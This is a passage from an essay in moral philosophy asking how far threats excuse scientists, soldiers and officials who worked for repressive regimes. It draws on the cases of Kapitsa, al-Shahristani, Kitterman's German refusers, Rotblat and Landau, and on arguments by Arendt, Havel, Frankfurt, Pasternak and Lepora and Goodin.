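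Within two months Kapitsa was asking to leave. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) quotes two of his letters to Stalin. In the first, dated 3 October 1945, Kapitsa wrote that scientists should one day have the standing that the patriarch of the church once had beside the emperor, and that men like Beria should start learning to respect them. Stalin did not answer. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, listing the project's faults. He argued that it needed one plan and one commander, and that administrators' orders should require a scientist's signature. He compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa asked "very insistently" to be released, and Stalin released him in December.

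Kapitsa was punished later, for a different stated reason. David Holloway, reviewing the published letters in The New York Review of Books in 1990, writes that Beria asked Stalin for permission to arrest Kapitsa, which would almost certainly have led to his death. Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A government commission then condemned Kapitsa's method of making oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin signed a decree dismissing him from his institute. Kozhevnikov found no document proving that Beria arranged this, although he thinks it likely.

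Nuremberg Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) describes what followed as house arrest. In Kozhevnikov's more detailed account, Kapitsa moved to his country house because his Moscow home stood on the institute's land. He did small experiments there and held university chairs for most of the time until January 1950, when he lost his last one, apparently for missing the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. The Academy of Sciences had formally endorsed his dismissal, but its president privately asked another institute to hire him. Kapitsa got his own institute back in 1955, after Stalin's death and Beria's fall.

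### Did he object to the bomb?

JTA's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated a *New York Times* report that Kapitsa had refused to work on nuclear weapons and had insisted on judging the direction of his own research. Many people in the West came to believe he had taken a moral stand against the bomb.

Holloway finds no support in Kapitsa's letters for the story that he was unwilling to work on the bomb. The story seems to have started with Beria, who spread it to make Kapitsa look unpatriotic. Kapitsa objected to Beria's heavy-handed management and to copying the Americans when there might be a cheaper and quicker route, but he did not oppose a Soviet bomb. Kozhevnikov suggests that Kapitsa may not even have wanted to resign. He had gained control of the oxygen programme in 1943 by complaining to the leadership about the people running it, and he may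 have hoped that the same approach would work again.

The lack of moral argument in Kapitsa's letters proves little by itself, because a man who thought the bomb was wicked would hardly have told Stalin so. A Soviet nuclear physicist interviewed by the American broadcaster WGBH said that expressing pacifist views openly would have been dangerous. But Kapitsa went well beyond keeping quiet, since he explained to Stalin how to get the bomb sooner. During his years out of favour he also worked on energy beams for use against aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest politicians in the military value of his research. He may have had moral doubts that he never wrote down, but neither historian reports any evidence of them.

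He came closest to a moral complaint when he said that he felt "responsible for the whole thing" but had no power to do it his way. He probably meant responsible for its success. Still, a scientist with more serious worries could make the same complaint, because it is unreasonable to hold someone responsible for work they cannot direct.

Kapitsa objected to how the bomb project was run rather than to the bomb itself, but his case still suggests how the leadership saw people who withdrew. Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, took notes at a meeting with Stalin in January 1946, a month after Kapitsa's release. According to his notes, someone there expressed misgivings about whom Kapitsa and three other senior physicists were really working for, and whether their work benefited the Motherland. If a man who wanted a better-run bomb project aroused that suspicion, an open moral objector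 would probably have fared worse.

Stalin read Kapitsa's letters and may have enjoyed protecting him from Beria, but a young, less famous theorist could not count on such attention or protection. In November 1937 the secret police shot Lev Shubnikov, a leading low-temperature physicist, on false charges of treason. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010) argues that the men who built the bomb almost certainly knew about the shooting. Staying in the project gave them some protection. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons laboratory, could ring Beria and tell him not to exile someone because he needed the man, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. A physicist who left would have lost that protection even if nobody set out to punish him.

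### Two Iraqi scientists

Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist and the chief scientific adviser to Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, refused more directly and suffered far more for it. Wilson Center's short biography, *Hussain Al-Shahristani*, lists him as a political prisoner from 1979 to 1991 for refusing to help the regime build an atomic weapon. Bondoc (2003), in *Iraqi dissident*, reports that he was imprisoned for eleven years and tortured, and I21CQ's *Hussain Al-Shahristani* reports that he spent ten of those years in solitary confinement. He escaped during the Gulf War and fled to Iran.

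His wife Bernice described her monthly prison visits in The Irish Times' *Two survivors who witnessed Saddam's brutality*. On execution days, relatives waited outside with coffins on their cars, and her son once asked whether one of the boxes was for his father.

Most of this account comes from al-Shahristani and his family. There is some outside support for the torture. A person who heard him testify in Geneva in September 1991 recalls in SHR Monitor that he showed listeners the hand he said his torturers had drilled through. The reason for his arrest is less certain. According to an interview in The Independent, he had earlier protested to colleagues about the arrests and executions of his fellow Shia Muslims. That alone could have put him in prison in 1979, so the demand to work on a bomb may have been only part of the reason, or may have come later.

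He was not always a reliable witness about the regime. In 2003 he correctly told Bondoc that Iraq had no nuclear arms, but he also said it was hiding thousands of tons of ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors did not find after the invasion. He had been out of the country for twelve years by then, so the mistake hardly weakens his account of his own torture, but it is a reason for caution about what he says the government intended.

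Jafar Dhia Jafar, a British-trained physicist at the same commission, by most accounts spoke up for al-Shahristani after the arrest. The security services detained him too, from early 1980, for about twenty months. They released him in 1981, a few months after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and he went on to lead the secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Here too we depend heavily on what Jafar and his colleagues said later. The Israeli attack may also have changed his mind as well as the government's.

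If al-Shahristani was kept in prison for refusing, Jafar had unusually good reason to expect the same. He knew what had happened to his colleague and had himself spent more than a year in custody, so his fear when he was released was reasonable. But fear doesn't necessarily explain everything he did as head of the programme over the next decade, because a frightened man can do the minimum and Jafar had a great deal of discretion.

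Al-Shahristani showed far more than reasonable firmness by enduring ten years of solitary confinement. His refusal proves that refusing was possible, but not that Jafar could have been expected to refuse.

### Germans who would not shoot

The best collection of documented refusals concerns soldiers, policemen and officials. In *Those Who Said "No!"*, Kitterman (1988) assembled 85 cases of Germans who refused to take part in killing unarmed civilians or Soviet prisoners of war. He took them from West German war crimes investigation and trial files, mainly those in the central archive at Ludwigsburg. He writes that soldiers and police commonly believed during the war that refusing such an order would endanger their lives or their families, but he found no proof that anyone had died for refusing.

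In 49 of the 85 cases, or 58%, the man reported no bad consequences at all. Fourteen led to a transfer, often back to Germany, and fifteen to reprimands or to threats that superiors mostly did not carry out. Seven men lost rank or missed promotion. Three went to combat units as a punishment, and one of them died in action. (Some cases fall under more than one heading.)

In November 1941 Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant and lawyer, was ordered to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot. He refused, called his men together and told them that shooting defenceless people was a crime. An SS court tried him, and he was held in the Buchenwald concentration camp until the end of the war, though he kept his rank and officer's pay. Kitterman attributes his imprisonment to the charge of undermining the troops' fighting spirit, because Hornig had taught his men that the law allowed them to refuse.

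The distinction is less sharp than Kitterman suggests, since people who refuse openly naturally explain why. But it is useful in practice, because a soldier who gives his reasons may persuade the rest of his platoon to refuse too. Similarly, a scientist who pleaded bad health could expect a transfer, but one who called a meeting of the laboratory could expect something much worse.

Nobody seems to have compiled a comparable set of cases for weapons scientists, largely because the courts had no reason to trace a chemist who had turned down a post. In the case of the shootings, some of the men charged after the war pleaded that refusing would have meant death, so the courts had to find out what had happened to people who did refuse.

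Kitterman's figures are hard to apply to scientists and engineers. German military law recognised that some orders were criminal, and six of the refusers relied on their knowledge of the rules, but an engineer who declined to design a bomber had no such rule to cite. A firing squad could also easily do without one reluctant man, whereas a state that needs a particular physicist has more reason to put pressure on him, though also more reason to keep him alive.

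### What the surviving files leave out

Kitterman acknowledges that many cases are too poorly documented to establish exactly what happened. A man shot on the spot for refusing could not give evidence in 1960, and a court might have recorded a refusal as mutiny or desertion. Kitterman did not consult the court-martial records at Potsdam, in the former East Germany, until 1991, after he had published the study. More than two-thirds of his 85 refusers were officers, who knew the rules and the chain of command better than privates did.

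Even if none of the 85 cases had ended in death, the risk for each refusal could still be as high as about 3.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The cases are also not a random sample. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities had shot one refuser in ten, but that a dead refuser was only a tenth as likely as a living one to leave a file that a historian could find. A collection of 85 cases would then contain about one death on average, and would have about a 40% chance of containing none.

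Some of the refusals in the files may also never have happened. Much of the evidence is testimony that the refusers themselves gave to investigators fifteen or twenty years later, and anyone who had served near the killings had a motive to remember refusing.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* shows how unevenly the evidence survives. In October 1941 a battalion commander ordered his three company commanders to kill the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once and one reportedly refused. The third stalled until the order came in writing, then retreated to his office while his sergeant carried it out. Historians know the third commander's story in detail because a German court later tried him, but prosecutors have little reason to open a file on a man who refused to commit a crime.

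The best reason to trust Kitterman's main finding is that the defendants' lawyers badly needed an example of a man who had died for refusing, and apparently could not establish one. According to JTA's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen found only 14 cases, among hundreds, in which defendants claimed that refusal had led to death, a camp or a penal unit, and the courts upheld none of them. If executions for refusing had been common, a lawyer would probably have found one. By 1995 Kitterman had 135 cases and still no deaths, according to Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*. The risk of death was therefore probably low, at least for officers, although nobody can say that it was zero.

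Some kinds of refusal were dangerous. Garbe's *Erschossen am Höltigbaum* ("Shot at Höltigbaum") describes opponents of military service whom the army's courts persecuted, some of whom were shot by firing squads in Hamburg. The regime often tolerated soldiers who refused to shoot civilians but were willing to fight, and killed men who refused to fight at all. A private who had heard of such executions could easily have concluded that any disobedience would get him killed.

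### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team working on the American atomic bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he traces his part in it to his 1939 experiments in Poland, which showed that splitting uranium releases neutrons and led him to realise that a chain reaction might be possible. He left after it became clear in late 1944 that Germany was not close to having a bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

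Joseph Rotblat later said he came under some pressure when he left the Manhattan Project. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He rebutted the accusation, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. But nobody imprisoned him or ended his career. He went back to physics in Britain and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

His colleagues therefore cannot plead duress by saying they had no way out. Many did not want to leave, because they thought the work was right or found it too interesting to stop. A scientist who had joined only to prevent a German monopoly needed a new justification for staying after that danger had passed, beyond the fact that he was already there.

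### What refusing cost, and what it changed

The table lists these refusals alongside that of Bernhard Griese, a police battalion commander from Kitterman's study. I left out Jafar because it is unclear whether he refused to work on the bomb before he agreed to lead the programme.

| Person | Demand | Means of refusal | Penalty | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Help to direct the bomb project | Letters to Stalin complaining of mismanagement | Lost his institute for over eight years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
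| Al-Shahristani, from 1979 | Help to build a bomb | Direct refusal, by his own account | About eleven years in prison, with torture | The programme went on under Jafar |
| Hornig, 1941 | Have 780 prisoners shot | Open refusal, with reasons given to his men | Buchenwald until 1945 | Others did the shooting while his unit sealed off the site |
| Griese, 1941 | Lend men for a mass shooting | Insisted on a written order from his own superior | An investigation, later dropped | The SS security service shot 365 Jews while he was travelling |
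| Rotblat, 1944 | Carry on at Los Alamos | Resigned | Suspicion of spying | The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 |

None of these men stopped the work. In another of Kitterman's cases, a police major at Sumy, in Ukraine, refused to execute people without seeing court sentences against them, which led to an order keeping police units like his out of executions. German police battalions still kept shooting Jews elsewhere.

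The penalties for refusing varied much more than the results, and the seriousness of the demand does not explain why. Griese refused to help with a massacre and kept his command, while Kapitsa lost his institute after a quarrel about management. The penalty depended more on who made the demand, how publicly the man refused, and whether he had a powerful protector. A scientist deciding whether to refuse could seldom be sure of any of these.

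### If the fear was mistaken

Suppose a policeman in 1941 took part in a shooting because he was convinced he would be killed if he refused, when in fact he would only have been transferred. His fear cannot justify what he did, since the killing saved nobody, but it may still excuse him.

A real threat does not excuse a man whose decision it did not influence, as in Frankfurt's example of Jones, so a threat excuses him only if he acted out of fear of it. It seems fairer to let a reasonable fear excuse him equally whether or not the danger was real. Otherwise, two men who had the same evidence and were equally frightened would deserve different amounts of blame only because the officer threatening one of them was bluffing.

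How far fear excuses a man then depends largely on whether the fear was reasonable. The belief that one has no choice is comforting, and a man who would rather not stand out among his comrades has a motive to hold it, so it matters what he did to find out whether it was true. Asking for a transfer, pleading bad nerves and demanding a written order were fairly low-risk ways of testing the danger, and the refusers in Kitterman's study used all of them. A man who tried none of these, and had seen a comrade step aside unharmed, could not reasonably claim to be certain that he would die for refusing. We should also expect a man ordered to shoot people to look harder for a way out than an engineer told to copy a drawing.

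Someone who sincerely feared the consequences of refusing, but was careless about whether his fear was justified, is less to blame than a man who killed willingly. He is still seriously at fault, because other people's lives depended on whether he was right.

On this view, a Soviet bomb physicist in 1946 had a fairly strong excuse for staying, provided fear was really what kept him there. He knew that the police had shot innocent physicists and that Kapitsa had lost his institute. He could not have known that Stalin had told Beria not to touch Kapitsa, or whether Stalin would do the same for him. If he concluded that leaving would put him in a camp, he may have been wrong, but he was being reasonable given what he knew.

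A physicist who stayed at Los Alamos because he feared ruin would have had much less evidence for his fear. But Rotblat had promised to stay silent, so his colleagues lacked the best evidence against it, which was that one of them had left for reasons of conscience and come to little harm. Governments that keep refusals secret make such fears harder to correct, and are partly to blame for what people do because of them.

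## Is doing the work the same as supporting it?

Two Soviet physicists might have done the same calculations for a bomb, one because he feared being sent to a camp and the other because he wanted his country to have the weapon. Most of us would blame the frightened man less, if at all. In her 1964 essay, Arendt argued that adults who say they merely obeyed a regime were in fact supporting it, which gives us a reason to doubt that the two men differ as much as they seem to.

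### Arendt's argument against obedience

Defendants from Nuremberg to the Eichmann trial argued that no organisation can survive unless people obey their superiors and the law. Arendt thought this sounded convincing only because it equated consent with obedience.

She begins with James Madison's remark that all governments rest on consent, and she applies it even to tyrannies. She adds that nobody, however strong, can accomplish anything without help. A leader starts an enterprise and many other people carry it through, so he is never more than the first among equals. The people who seem to obey him are really helping him, and he would be helpless if they stopped. A child or a slave, by contrast, becomes helpless by refusing to cooperate. "An adult consents where a child obeys," she writes. She concludes that we should ask a man who carried out a regime's orders why he supported it, not why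 he obeyed.

According to Arendt, very few people in the Third Reich wholeheartedly agreed with the regime's late crimes, but a great many were willing to commit them. A great advantage of her view is that it doesn't accept private disagreement as an excuse, since that would excuse most of the people who made those crimes possible.

The weak point in Arendt's argument is the word "support", which can mean helping something to happen or accepting that it should. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014), Johannes Lang takes her to mean acceptance, so that a person who submits to an authority recognises its right to give orders. But the premise about leaders and helpers only shows that the regime needs help. A state that wants a bomber needs its engineers' calculations, which are just as useful if the engineers fear the guards as if they respect the government.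 Arendt has to rely on Madison's remark to get from help to acceptance. She doesn't defend the remark, and it is least plausible where a government relies most on guards.

Lang contrasts Arendt's view with that of the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who published the first results of his obedience experiments in 1963. Most of Milgram's volunteers, all ordinary Americans, were willing to give an innocent person what they believed were strong electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Milgram thought this confirmed what Arendt had written about Eichmann. On her own account, though, the volunteers were not simply obeying, because they had accepted the scientist's right to instruct them. That is a reasonable description of people nobody had threatened, but not of someone at gunpoint, whose fear explains what he does whether or not he thinks the gunman has any right to give orders.

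### Does a prison engineer count as a slave?

The inmates of a sharashka seem to fit the exception for slaves. But their case is unclear under Arendt's test, which is who becomes helpless when the cooperation stops. An engineer who refused alone would have gone back to the mines and the bureau would have carried on, which makes him look like a slave. But if all of them had refused, there would have been no aircraft, because their jailers could not have designed one.

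Arendt compares a single slave with a whole population of citizens, and much of the contrast comes from the difference in numbers. A plantation owner whose slaves all stopped work would have had no crop, and Hitler would not have been helpless if one civil servant had resigned.

The exception makes more sense if it depends on what a person can withdraw to. The people Arendt admired under the Nazis had retired from public life and avoided any post in which the regime would require their support. An inmate of Bureau No. 29 had no private life to retire to. He could avoid his post only by taking another in the same prison system, probably at hard labor. So I think the exception covers him, at least for accepting the assignment. Arendt says that when a defendant calls himself a cog in a machine, the court will ask why he became one. The prisoner can answer that the police arrested him, but Eichmann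 had no such answer.

The exception covers fewer of the other people who could not leave. Kapitsa, for example, managed to leave the bomb project even though he could not leave the country. Even for prisoners, the exception does not necessarily cover everything they did. Korolev did more than obey orders when he requested a transfer to rocket engines, even if he did so out of love for rocketry.

Arendt also accepts "complete powerlessness" as a valid excuse, but she uses it to defend people who withdrew. Former officials had called them irresponsible for washing their hands of what was happening around them, and Arendt replied that nobody can take responsibility for public affairs without at least a little political power. Powerlessness therefore excuses people for not resisting, but she does not offer it as a defence to those who took part, as a trapped scientist might have done. She says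 that those who had withdrawn chose to die when the regime tried to force them to participate. That is far more than the law of duress expects of anyone, and she may not have expected it of everyone either, since she also says that it is not everybody's business to be a saint or a hero.

### The greengrocer's sign

In *The Power of the Powerless*, the playwright and dissident Václav Havel (1978) describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He does not care whether they unite. Head office sent him the sign, everyone displays one, and he could get into trouble if he refused. By displaying it, he communicates that he knows what is expected of him and would like to be left in peace. He would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient, and the slogan spares him that embarrassment.

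Hardly anyone reads the greengrocer's sign. A woman shopping for tomatoes won't notice it, although she may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour earlier, and he won't notice hers when he visits her office. But everyone is aware of the thousands of slogans as a whole, which Havel calls the panorama. It reminds people what others are doing and what they must do themselves if they want a quiet life. The greengrocer and the office worker each make it a little harder for the other to refuse, so each is both a victim of the system and one of its instruments.

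Havel locates the harm in the public act of displaying the sign. People passing the shop cannot see the greengrocer's private doubts, so those doubts do not reduce the pressure the sign puts on them. The authorities do not need him to believe the slogan, as long as he behaves as though he does.

Havel thinks that shows of loyalty work only if everyone joins in, because one open exception shows everybody that they can stop. This explains why people would punish his greengrocer so heavily for something so small. If the greengrocer stopped displaying slogans, stopped voting in sham elections and said what he thought at meetings, he would lose his job as manager and be sent to the warehouse on lower pay. He would also lose his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might not get into higher education. Most of the people punishing him would have nothing against him and would be acting under the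 same pressure that once made him put up the sign.

An introduction to the essay quotes some evidence that refusing can have this effect. Zbigniew Bujak, an activist in the Polish trade union Solidarity, recalled that he and his colleagues at the Ursus factory had begun to doubt that speaking out was worth the risk when Havel's essay reached them in 1979. It persuaded them to continue, and by August 1980 they could see that the management and the party were afraid of them. But Bujak belonged to a movement that succeeded, and we would be less likely to hear from a greengrocer who took down his sign and was sent to the warehouse without achieving anything.

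Only part of this applies to engineers. An engineer in a secret weapons laboratory displays nothing to the public, and her designs would be just as dangerous if nobody ever learned that she had made them. But her colleagues can see her, and a newcomer who never hears anyone object will soon conclude that objecting is unacceptable. Signing a public letter or giving a speech in praise of the missile would be much more like the greengrocer's sign, and such gestures are often easier to refuse than the work itself. A scientist who would go to prison if she stopped designing might be able to miss a ceremony by saying she has a cold, and Havel's argument gives her a reason to do so even though it makes no difference to the missile.

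Havel thinks some people are guiltier than others. The greengrocer has little power and is only slightly involved, while the prime minister has much more and is far more deeply involved. But he thinks no one's position makes their guilt unlimited or completely absolves them. That seems fair for people who risked a worse job. Havel contrasts the system he lived under with dictatorships that rule by open force, and it is harder to insist that a man who would have been sent back to Kolyma is still partly guilty.

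Havel and Arendt are right that insincere cooperation does damage. But blame also depends on why a person cooperated, so an insincere person may be less to blame than a sincere one.

### Acting under a threat, and acting because of it

People who cannot leave often say they had no choice. They rely on the principle that we are responsible for what we did only if we could have done otherwise. Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that this principle is false.

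The stubborn Jones had already made up his mind and did not care about the threat. He is not a counterexample, because he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt also imagines versions of Jones who do care about the threat.

In one case, the threat terrifies Jones so much that he forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone. Frankfurt says Jones is not responsible for the act, although he may be fully responsible for making the decision. In another, Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

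One might object that this last Jones could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but prefers not to interfere. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will make him do it by whatever means it takes, including threats, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be strange to excuse him because of a man who did nothing. Frankfurt concludes that someone is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

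1000-Word Philosophy's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (2014) describes a reply called the flicker defence. It says that Jones had an alternative, because he decided on his own when he could have been coerced instead. Frankfurt admits that this was up to Jones, but points out that he would have performed the same action either way. The dispute matters for theories of free will but makes little difference to a prison engineer. Both sides can agree that working because he wants the bomber built is different from working because of the guards. If the flicker defence is right, his reason for working may be the only thing he controls.

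In Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility," Jones acts for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have forced him to do the same thing if he had decided otherwise. An engineer who would have built the bomber without being forced is in much the same position, except that he knows about the threat.

Mixed motives are harder to judge. Frankfurt says that someone who acts partly because he has no alternative, and partly because he really wants to, may well be responsible. Applied strictly, this would take away a prisoner's excuse as soon as he started to enjoy the work, which seems too harsh. Suppose he is frightened of the camp but also finds the aerodynamics fascinating. His enjoyment may make him work harder, but without the threat he would have studied aerodynamics at a university and never worked on a bomber. It would be fairer to take away his excuse only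 if his other motives would have been enough, without the threat, to make him build bombers for this government.

### Would they stay if leaving were cheap?

Avia Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, uses a similar idea to ask which citizens can fairly be expected to pay when their state compensates its victims, which is a different question from who deserves blame. She argues that people who willingly take part in their state share the duty to repair its wrongs, including those they opposed. According to Schwenkenbecher, in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, this would apply to the Spaniards who protested against the Iraq war in 2003, when polls found that more than 90% of the country rejected it. Another example is a pacifist scientist in a laboratory funded by the defence ministry, who counts as an author of the state's military actions.

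So far this resembles Arendt's position, but Pasternak adds that participation must be genuine. As Collins explains in a review of the book, participation is genuine if someone could leave without unreasonable hardship, or would still take part if they could. The pacifist therefore participates genuinely if she could reasonably resign, but a prisoner who would walk out as soon as the gates opened does not.

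Pasternak applies this to Iraqis at the time of the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Most of them took part in their state by serving in the army, attending rallies or informing on dissidents, but she thinks repression and brainwashing should make us wary of holding them responsible for what the state did. The abstract of her book, *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, extends the point to most citizens of undemocratic states, who do not participate "in the full sense".

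This is a sensible way to divide a bill, but we should be careful about using it to assign blame. A man who informed on his neighbour may owe Kuwait nothing and still owe his neighbour a great deal. Pasternak allows for this, because she wants other countries to stop charging the whole population and pursue the individuals to blame for the regime's wrongs.

Pasternak's test can also give a different result from Frankfurt's. The Jones who panicked had already decided to act, so he would presumably have done so without the threat, which would make him a genuine participant in her sense. Frankfurt excuses him because he acted out of fear. For a single act committed in terror, Frankfurt's verdict seems right. But nobody stays in a panic through ten years of designing missiles, so for work that lasts that long, it is more useful to know what the person would have done if the threat had gone away.

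Someone can want to leave without objecting to the work. Imagine a chemist who makes nerve gas in a closed country and would emigrate if she could, because chemists earn twice as much abroad. By Pasternak's test, her participation is not genuine. But she doesn't object to making nerve gas, and would happily do it for a foreign employer. To judge whether the threat excuses her, we should ask whether she would still make nerve gas if she could have equally good work that harmed nobody.

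Schwenkenbecher similarly objects that a test based on people's attitudes excuses the wrong people. Professional criminals and corrupt leaders exploit the state without feeling that they belong to it. Other people feel alienated from a decent state because they believe absurd things about it. She suggests alienation should perhaps count only if someone has taken reasonable care over the beliefs behind it.

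A corrupt director of a weapons institute may privately despise the government and work for it only to get a villa and a car. He doesn't endorse its aims, but he is a cynic rather than a dissenter, and his contempt doesn't excuse his work. If anything, it makes him worse than a colleague who sincerely believes that the weapons will keep people safe.

### A formula for blame

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin 2013) tried to summarise in a formula the different things that seem to affect how much someone is to blame. Lepora and Goodin count someone as complicit even if she did not know that she was contributing to a wrong, as long as she should have known. They stress that she need not share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him.

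This makes complicity very broad. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their theory, counts a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint as complicit in the robbery. It also counts an engineer as complicit if she helps build an oppressive system to avoid being dismissed. But a person can be complicit without deserving blame, as the teller is.

The book treats the blame for an act of complicity as a function of four factors. The summary writes it as a sum, which in simpler letters is:

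**blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)**

R is the person's responsibility for contributing. It depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing, and whether she knew or should have known that what she was contributing to was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, R is zero and so is the blame. B is the badness of the wrong the others commit. C is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could have reversed it. S is the extent to which she shares the wrongdoers' purpose.

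An example shows why R and B need to be separate. Sam gets Jim to shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done the worse thing, because he killed somebody and Sam only induced him to. But Sam acted freely and Jim acted under duress, so Lepora and Goodin conclude that Sam is more to blame.

The table shows four worked cases for people who make the same contribution to the same weapon. An enthusiast shares the project's purpose, and a dissenter does not. All the numbers are invented, and I set B at 10 and C at 0.3 throughout.

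| Person | R | S | R × B × C | R × S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped dissenter | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Free dissenter | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Threatened enthusiast who works because of the threat | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Threatened enthusiast who would have done the work anyway | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The free dissenter's score shows that disapproving of a project removes the blame for supporting it but not the blame for contributing to it. If the project is wrong, the pacifist in the defence laboratory is therefore to blame for her contribution, though she is less to blame than a colleague who believes in the project. A serious threat reduces both kinds of blame.

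The two enthusiasts receive the same threat and hold the same opinions, but one scores five times as much as the other. We can't use the formula to decide which score a real person should get, because that depends on what we mean by acting voluntarily. If acting voluntarily means having a tolerable alternative, both should get the lower score. If Frankfurt is right, the score depends on whether the threat was the reason for the work, and someone who would have done it anyway gets the higher score.

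Someone who supports a project's aim may still need a threat to make him work on it. A physicist might want his country to have the bomb but prefer that other people build it, because the work is dangerous or because he would rather study stars. He approves of the aim but does not endorse the project in the full sense, since he would not have pursued it without the threat.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

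Some of the comparisons in the table would hold whatever numbers we chose. When two people make the same contribution to the same wrong, the freer one is more to blame if they have the same opinions, and the one who shares the purpose is more to blame if they are equally free. But we can't reliably use the formula to compare a free dissenter with a trapped enthusiast. The dissenter comes out worse in the table, by 3 to 1.6, but that depends on my setting S at 5, and the theory gives no way to convert units of shared purpose into units of harm. If S were more than 12, the trapped enthusiast would come out worse. He would also come out worse, at 3.2, if S stayed at 5 and his R were 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would be just as easy to defend.

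The second half of the sum also leaves out how bad the wrong is. Suppose a free enthusiast helps with a minor wrong (B = 1). He scores 0.3 for the contribution and 5 for sharing the purpose. His total of 5.3 makes him more to blame than the free dissenter who helped with something ten times worse. We could avoid that result by giving him a lower S because his purpose was only slightly bad, but then S would no longer measure only how far he shares the purpose.

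Attitudes may also count twice. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, C depends partly on whether someone eagerly adopts the wrongdoers' plan or merely complies with it, and a similar attitude counts again under S. This is partly justified, because enthusiasts often do better work and so contribute more to the harm. If enthusiasm doubled C to 0.6, the free enthusiast's score would rise from 8 to 11. But it would be better to raise C only when someone actually contributes more, since a talented prisoner who is miserable may contribute more than an enthusiast with mediocre skills.

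The most serious problem is that R, in the summary's version, depends on voluntariness and knowledge but not on how bad the wrong is. Under the test of reasonable firmness, whether a threat excuses someone also depends on what he did. Suppose that fear of a labour camp makes a trapped dissenter help to test a nerve agent on prisoners, so that B is 100, while C is still 0.3. He scores 6 if we keep R at 0.2, but 18 if we decide that the threat excuses him much less in this case and raise R to 0.6. To choose between those scores, we first have to decide how much a person should be willing to suffer rather than help to do something so terrible, which is the judgement the formula was supposed to help us make.

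## How can compliance be told from endorsement?

A threat excuses someone less if he would have done the work anyway, but only he can report directly on whether he would have, and he wants the excuse. Once a regime has fallen, nearly everyone who served it claims to have opposed it inwardly, so the claim is very weak evidence. Suppose that 30 out of 100 weapons scientists objected to the work, and that afterwards all 30 say so, along with 56 of the other 70. Only 30 of the 86 who make the claim are sincere, so hearing a scientist make it should raise our estimate of the chance that he objected from 30% to about 35%.

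Someone who grumbled about his superiors in 1943 can easily, and sincerely, remember it in 1946 as opposition. Evidence from the time is more reliable, because people produced it before they knew they would have to explain themselves. But a sensible dissenter in a dictatorship puts very little in writing, and the secret police are the most likely to have recorded his opinions.

### Landau's police file

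Lev Landau was the leading Soviet theoretical physicist of his generation and worked at Kapitsa's institute in Moscow. According to Kozhevnikov's profile in Physics World (2002), the police arrested Landau on 28 April 1938 over a leaflet that called on comrades to save socialism from Stalin's "criminal" clique. He had probably dictated the leaflet, or at least approved it. Kapitsa got him out a year later by promising in writing to prevent any further "counter-revolutionary" acts, but the state never withdrew the charges. Kapitsa was in disgrace for most of the years Landau spent on the bomb, so if Landau had refused to work on it, both of them could have suffered.

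Landau's opinion of his classified work survives mainly in the KGB's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957), a secret report to the party's Central Committee. It describes him as hostile to the whole Soviet system and quotes him calling himself "an educated slave". In January 1953 he told a close friend that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the passport entry that recorded him as Jewish. He said classified work gave him "some influence".

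Landau did not explain why he needed the influence, but he probably wanted it for protection. That month the Soviet press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of plotting to murder the country's leaders. Boris Ioffe (2004), one of Landau's students, recalls in his memoir *Без ретуши* ("Without Retouching") that the institute had already set up a second theory department because Landau's had too many Jews in it. The institute's party secretary was also trying to have Landau replaced, but Stalin died before the secretary could do it.

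His remark about Clause 5 meant that he would not do the work without the pressure, which is close to a definition of compliance. The KGB also wrote that in 1952 he was determined to do as little as possible on nuclear weapons. According to an informer, he said that a reasonable person should keep away from such practical work, but had to make every refusal very carefully.

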